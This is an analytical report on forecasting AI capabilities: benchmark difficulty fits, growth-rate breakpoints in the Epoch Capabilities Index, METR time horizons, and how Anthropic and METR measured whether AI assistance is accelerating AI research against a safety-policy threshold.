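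Low scores on Tier 4 were also noisy. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but Epoch AI counted eight different problems across both, so the model solved only four of them both times.

### What a 2025 fit could have predicted

The early index and the current one use the same two anchors, so their values are comparable to within about 3 points. This allows a rough test of Tier 4. In the early data, Epoch AI gave o4-mini a capability of 143.5 at its high reasoning setting. The model scored 10% on valid problems. The next table shows what curves through that point, with different assumed slopes, would have predicted for GPT-6 Astra, which had a value of 166 in September 2026.

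| Assumed slope per point | Implied difficulty | Predicted score for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (as for WeirdML) | 170 | 41% |
| 0.18 (as for FrontierMath's easier tiers) | 155 | 87% |
| 0.21 (as for ARC-AGI) | 154 | 93% |

The score of 98% is above all three predictions. A forecaster in 2025 who knew GPT-6 Astra's future capability exactly could still have predicted anything from 41% to 93%, because o4-mini's three solved problems gave no information about the slope. A curve through both scores has a slope of about 0.27 and a difficulty of about 152. This slope is consistent with Lewis's finding that newer benchmarks tend to have steeper slopes.

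This slope is probably too high, however, because GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics than its general value implies. Using its mathematics value, 170, lowers the slope to 0.23.

Tier 4's difficulty is still uncertain. The simplified fit to Epoch's scores mentioned earlier put the 50% point at 161.6. A logistic curve through that point and o4-mini's score would predict only 63% for GPT-6 Astra. One logistic curve can't match all these values closely, so the estimated difficulty depends on which scores the fit gives the most weight.

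FrontierMath's easier tiers allow a better test because many more language models had scores above zero in 2025. The logistic curve fitted to 25 of those scores had its halfway point at a capability of 156, or 151 after correction for the faulty problems. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the second version of these tiers, according to The Decoder. The uncorrected curve reaches 87% at 168, and the corrected one at 162. Epoch's September value for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, was 164, so 168 is probably too high for Claude Fable 5, while 162 is plausible.

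This result is encouraging for the logistic curve, which had to extrapolate from a highest corrected score of 47% to 87%. But nobody could have drawn the corrected curve in 2025, because Epoch had not yet found most of the errors. Claude Fable 5's estimated capability also depends partly on its FrontierMath scores, which makes some agreement with the curve likely.

Even a correct curve would often mispredict the score of a particular language model. GPT-5 mini at its high setting scored 20% on the easier tiers and o3 scored 10%, although both had a capability of about 144. Epoch AI's 90% intervals around its own curves are for the expected score at each capability, so individual language models can fall outside them.

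Before the revision, Epoch AI had also estimated, without using a curve, how much of FrontierMath was within reach. It counted the problems that any language model had ever solved (57%) and allowed for further successes with more attempts, which gave an upper limit of 70%. It then subtracted 10 percentage points for possible errors from the remaining 30% and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the language models of the time.

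The revision changes this conclusion. With an error rate of about 43%, only about 57% of the problems were valid, the same share that language models had already solved. If no faulty problem could be solved, the models had solved every valid problem at least once, and the 20% that seemed out of reach were all faulty. This overstates the case, because some of the errors were probably too small to prevent a correct answer from counting. A count of unsolved problems can be as misleading as a fitted difficulty when many of the problems have wrong answers.

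### Estimating difficulty from the questions

When no language model has been tested on a benchmark, the only information about its difficulty is in the questions. Truong and colleagues tried to predict difficulty from them. They used Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, to convert each question and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers, then used a linear equation to convert the list into a difficulty.

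They trained this equation on questions that language models had already answered, then used it to predict the difficulty of others. The predicted difficulties worked about as well as difficulties estimated from actual answers, both for predicting new answers and for measuring models' ability. A developer could therefore add questions to an existing benchmark without first testing each one on dozens of models.

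However, Truong and colleagues divided the questions at random, so the new ones were no harder on average than those used for training. The linear equation can predict a difficulty higher than any in its training data, but a random split gives little evidence about whether that prediction would be accurate.

They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It wrote 64 candidates for each request, and they kept the closest match. On new requests, the requested and predicted difficulty differed by 0.15 on average, which is small on a scale where one unit changes a 50% chance of success to 73%. But because this comparison used the difficulty predictor's own estimates, it shows only that the model learned to write questions whose predicted difficulty was close to the request. It doesn't show that other language models found the questions as hard as requested.

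In a separate check, 35 language models answered newly written questions for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The abilities estimated from these questions agreed well with those estimated from the original questions. For eight language models left out of the calibration, the correlation was 0.81. The check compared only ability estimates, so it doesn't show whether the hardest new questions were as hard as predicted.

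Truong and colleagues suggest that a question may be hard because its text is unlike anything in the training data, but they leave testing this to future work. If they are right, a predicted difficulty would become outdated when developers add similar text to their training data.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, define a question's difficulty by the demands it makes, without using any language model's score. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, with a description and three examples for every level. A language model then applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

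Unlike fitted difficulties, the ratings stay the same when new language models are added to the score table. For example, a question rated 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning would keep those ratings.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these predictors with a version of Llama they trained directly on the text of the questions. The next table gives the average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate language models.

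| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Llama trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | much lower than on new tasks |

The ratings therefore generalised better than the text, but they still lost accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks. The loss was 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The reasoning models were also the strongest of the 15, so the predictions lost the most accuracy for the models that matter most in a forecast.

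Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to the 20 benchmarks, which cover only some combinations of demands and contain very few extremely hard questions. Even at level 5, the best language models had success rates well above 0%.

The shortage of hard questions also affects the estimated abilities. Zhou and colleagues define an ability as the level of demand at which a language model has a 50% chance of success. For the strongest language models, this point can lie beyond level 5, where there are no separate levels. To complete the curve, the researchers added an artificial data point with a success rate of 0% at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight. Estimated abilities above 5 therefore depend partly on this point and its weight.

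Their main predictor, a random forest, can't predict that success will keep falling on questions harder than any in its training data. It sorts the training questions into groups by their ratings and averages the results within each group, so it gives any harder question roughly the success rate of the hardest group. The top rating also combines everything at level 5 and above, so a demanding exam question and a research problem that takes days could receive the same value.

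Zhou and colleagues held out questions, tasks and benchmarks, but did not separate easy questions from hard ones. Their AUC of 0.75 therefore measures how well their method predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks, some of which may have been easier than the training questions. To test predictions on harder questions directly, researchers could use the same ratings to fit a curve to questions with no rating above 3, predict the results on questions with ratings of 4 or 5, and compare the predictions with the answers they already have.

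## Capability trends over time and the comparison with task length

The Tier 4 calculations above took GPT-6 Astra's capability as given. A forecaster in 2025 would have had to predict it. The usual method is to plot the index values of past frontier models against their release dates, fit a straight line and extend it. The index itself is fitted without release dates, so the fitting doesn't force its values to follow a linear trend over time.

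### Why published growth rates differ

Ho and colleagues fitted one straight line to the capabilities of the language models released since 2023 that were the most capable when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the public index, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI then tested whether the pace had changed. It added some older language models, for a total of 17 frontier models between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

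Two lines nearly always fit better than one, so Epoch AI also applied two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier models 2,000 times, the two-line fit scored better in 90% of the samples on one criterion and in about 80% on the other. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smooth acceleration with no break.

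Progress before the break was also uneven. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose by 22 points in the 15 months from Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, to GPT-4, slightly faster than the pace after April 2024. It then rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months to GPT-4 Turbo. The pre-break rate of 8.3 averages a fast period and a nearly flat one. However, the early values have very wide intervals, and Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

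For its September 2026 estimate, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning language models, without requiring the lines to meet. It counted all language models up to and including GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except seven, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It counted all later ones as reasoning models. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models at the frontier of their group, and by 6 points a year across the 10 non-reasoning models at the frontier of theirs.

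| Fit | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, one line | 2023 to late 2025 | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, two joined lines | Break in April 2024 | 8, then 16 |
| Epoch AI, two joined lines | Break in April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| Epoch AI, non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the single line averages over the slower and faster periods. The non-reasoning line starts at GPT-4, so it leaves out the earlier rapid gains.

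The separate lines also explain why the joined lines bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. If extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. Because joined lines cannot jump, a sudden jump in September followed by faster growth would appear as a bend some months earlier, even if nothing changed that spring.

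One entry in the earlier data probably moved the break forward too. It listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a value of 132 and a release date of May 2024. The September 2026 data list two versions of the model, one released in May 2024 with a value of 127 and one released in September 2024 with a value of 133.

### Forecasts compared with later releases

Ho and colleagues tested their method by fitting a line to the frontier up to September 2024 and extending it by a year. The line slightly underestimated the language models that followed, and the error was larger when they included data from before 2023. They had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff date, because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model and the line was fitted only to non-reasoning ones.

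Their forecast can now be checked against a year of releases. They expected capability to reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, which implies roughly 167 points in November 2026. The record that month was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2, so the frontier was about half a year ahead of the forecast.

Epoch AI's reasoning line, which ends in June 2026, was more accurate at first. It gave about 166 for September, matching GPT-6 Astra's value that month. For Claude Fable 5.2's release on 9 November, it gave 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The actual value was 174. Part of the difference may come from changes to the index, since GPT-6 Astra's value rose by three points between September and November. Subtracting three points from Claude Fable 5.2's value would still leave it three points above the line. Two releases are too few to show whether the pace has changed again.

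Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more systematic test. It compared eight curves, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential curve and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted later releases, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

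Epoch AI ran this test on four measures of capability. The separate lines did best on three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (explained in the next part), and an index built from mathematics questions. On these three measures, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several steadily accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

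The fourth measure, an index built from the second version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

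Epoch AI knew where to divide the data because the change had already happened, so the success of the separate lines doesn't mean that anyone could have forecast the change. The first training period for the index ended in June 2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit a line to.

### Detecting a change of pace

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how soon their method would detect an acceleration. In a typical simulation, they generated 600 language models spanning ten years, with capability rising at a constant rate until 2027 and then twice as fast. They also generated 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty, and scores for each model on a quarter of them. They then fitted the index to these scores and looked for a breakpoint in the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the breakpoint exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

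With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all language models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose a real doubling is under way in 10 out of every 100 periods we check, and the method catches all of them. It will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so only about 23% of its alarms will be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

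Accelerations are probably harder to detect in real data than in the simulated data. Every simulated benchmark followed the same logistic equation that the fit assumes, and its difficulty did not depend on what language models could do. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores, they found a break in April 2024 with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below their threshold of 2. Under that threshold, they would not have reported the acceleration that now seems well supported.

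### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and has language models attempt the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. For example, a model with a horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours.

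The equation resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. A task's difficulty therefore doesn't depend on which language models have attempted it, and a task that no model has solved still has a place on the scale. However, the human times depend on who was timed, since an expert may finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day.

Ho and colleagues compared the two measures. They chose about 60% of the language models with a METR horizon at random, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and predicted the rest. R-squared was 0.85 on the held-out models. The conversion, with the horizon in minutes, is

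time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the exponent is 9.78 − 4.58 = 5.20, which gives a horizon of 181 minutes. One extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, and 4.5 extra points on the public index double it.

At a capability growth rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. The doubling time is ln 2/(3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues report it as about 4 months in a footnote but about 5 months in their main text. A doubling time of 5 months would require growth of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their 95% confidence interval.

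Their long-range forecast has a similar discrepancy. They convert a capability of 4.4 in October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Their figure seems to use 168-hour weeks and a capability nearer 4.5. A difference of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by 45%.

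The relationship was stronger than for most single benchmarks. The median R-squared for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten language models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R-squared, meaning it predicted horizons less accurately than assigning every language model the average would. This is surprising for a software benchmark, since METR's tasks are mostly about software.

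The figure of 0.85 comes from only about ten held-out language models, which Ho and colleagues chose at random rather than by recency. Both measures also rise over time, so they would correlate somewhat even if they measured quite different abilities. The next table compares the formula's results for Ho and colleagues' capability estimates with METR's measurements, as listed in Epoch AI's data.

| Language model | Capability | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR's measurement (minutes) |
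|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 | 39 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137 |

The formula captures the growth from minutes to hours, but it is much less accurate for comparing language models of similar capability. Claude Opus 4 and o1 have almost the same index score, but Claude Opus 4's measured horizon is more than twice as long. All three Claude models in the table have about double the predicted horizon, which fits their strength in software. OpenAI's reasoning models may fall short of their predicted horizons partly because METR tested them at medium reasoning, while their capability scores are for high reasoning.

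The comparison also has an upper limit, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. By the formula, 16 hours corresponds to about 161 on the public index, which the frontier passed in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's value of 174 converts to about 125 hours, or three working weeks, but METR can't confirm this with its current tasks.

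### Shared tasks and shared language models

Epoch AI found that its own capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. The two results would be strong evidence of a general acceleration if the measures were independent, but they cover many of the same language models. METR's tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the index includes many coding benchmarks. If developers trained language models especially hard on software, both measures would accelerate even if other abilities did not.

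The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a language model practises and receives a reward for success. Epoch AI warns in its April report that work that is harder to check may have improved more slowly.

Both measures also combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones. METR uses short software tasks at the low end of its scale and longer projects above them. If the harder tests separate language models more sharply than the equation allows for, progress will appear to speed up when language models move from the easier tests to the harder ones. This could happen on both scales in the same year, because both cover the same language models.

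Revenue would be a more independent check, since it relies on neither type of test. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that frontier AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total revenue growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

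### Are equal steps equal gains?

The claim that progress has accelerated depends on a point on the index representing the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. That assumption depends on the choice of a logistic curve, because other scales would fit the scores equally well. If each point above 127 counted for about half as much, the two lines that meet in April 2024 would become one straight line.

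Progress that looks steady on the index appears to accelerate sharply when the formula converts it to a time horizon. A rise from 130 to 150 points adds about three hours to the time horizon, while a rise from 150 to 170 adds about 64 hours.

Epoch says in its FAQ that equal steps on the index should in theory be equally impressive, although other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. *Epoch AI* also publishes curves that convert any index value into expected benchmark scores. These curves give a step on the scale a concrete meaning, but they come from the same logistic equation as the index, so they can't show that the steps are equal in any wider sense.

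A second objection is that people build benchmarks in response to language models. Benchmark creators often choose skills that have recently started to improve, since these best separate current language models. The growing number of reasoning, mathematics and coding benchmarks since 2024 could therefore have tilted the index towards the strengths of reasoning models.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose language models improve by a constant 6 points a year in one group of skills and a constant 18 in another. If the second group has a quarter of the weight in the index, the index rises by 9 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to three quarters, the index rises by 15 points a year. This increase in the index's growth rate is close to the one Epoch AI measured, even though neither group of skills improves any faster than before.

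The comparison of four measures answers part of this objection. The mathematics index also accelerated, which a shift from other subjects to mathematics can't explain. But its questions also changed, from the older problems of MATH Level 5 to much harder ones. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which could mean that a fixed set of tasks avoids the distortion, or that developers didn't train for such tasks. A better test would use varied tasks that researchers chose before 2024 and that language models still haven't saturated, but few such benchmarks exist.

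### How Anthropic uses the slope

Anthropic watches for acceleration on its internal version of the index because a rapid speed-up could mean that AI systems are helping to build better ones. To measure acceleration, it picks an earlier language model as the breakpoint, fits a line on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* give the results from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

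| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio covers a very short period. Anthropic published the system card only two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. If the later line runs between just Claude Opus 4.6 and the model the card describes, an error of one point in either value changes the slope by about 6 points a year. The mistaken anchor in the first release did not affect the ratios, because it stretched both slopes equally.

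Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but attributed this to advances by human researchers. The slope cannot show whether that is correct, because better algorithms raise benchmark scores whether people or AI systems discover them. In the next system card, Claude Opus 4.7 was one point above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, within the margin of error. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Anthropic publishes these values only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the image.

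METR later examined the question with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included language models from all developers. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier values are too low or because its language models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

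The public index shows a similar difference, part of which seems to come from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's best index value rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose 1.7 times as fast, by 22.4 points a year, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Over nearly the same periods, the frontier across all developers sped up only 1.2 times, from 14.8 points a year to 18.2. Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and led by June, so its speedup overstates that of the whole field. Each rate is calculated from a single language model at each end of the period, and the index values of these models have errors of several points.

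METR also used interviews, staffing figures and data on computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

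The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for faster progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A ratio of 1.9 is not enough on its own to establish this, because its interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes values both below and above 2. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future language models, not what it had observed from current ones.
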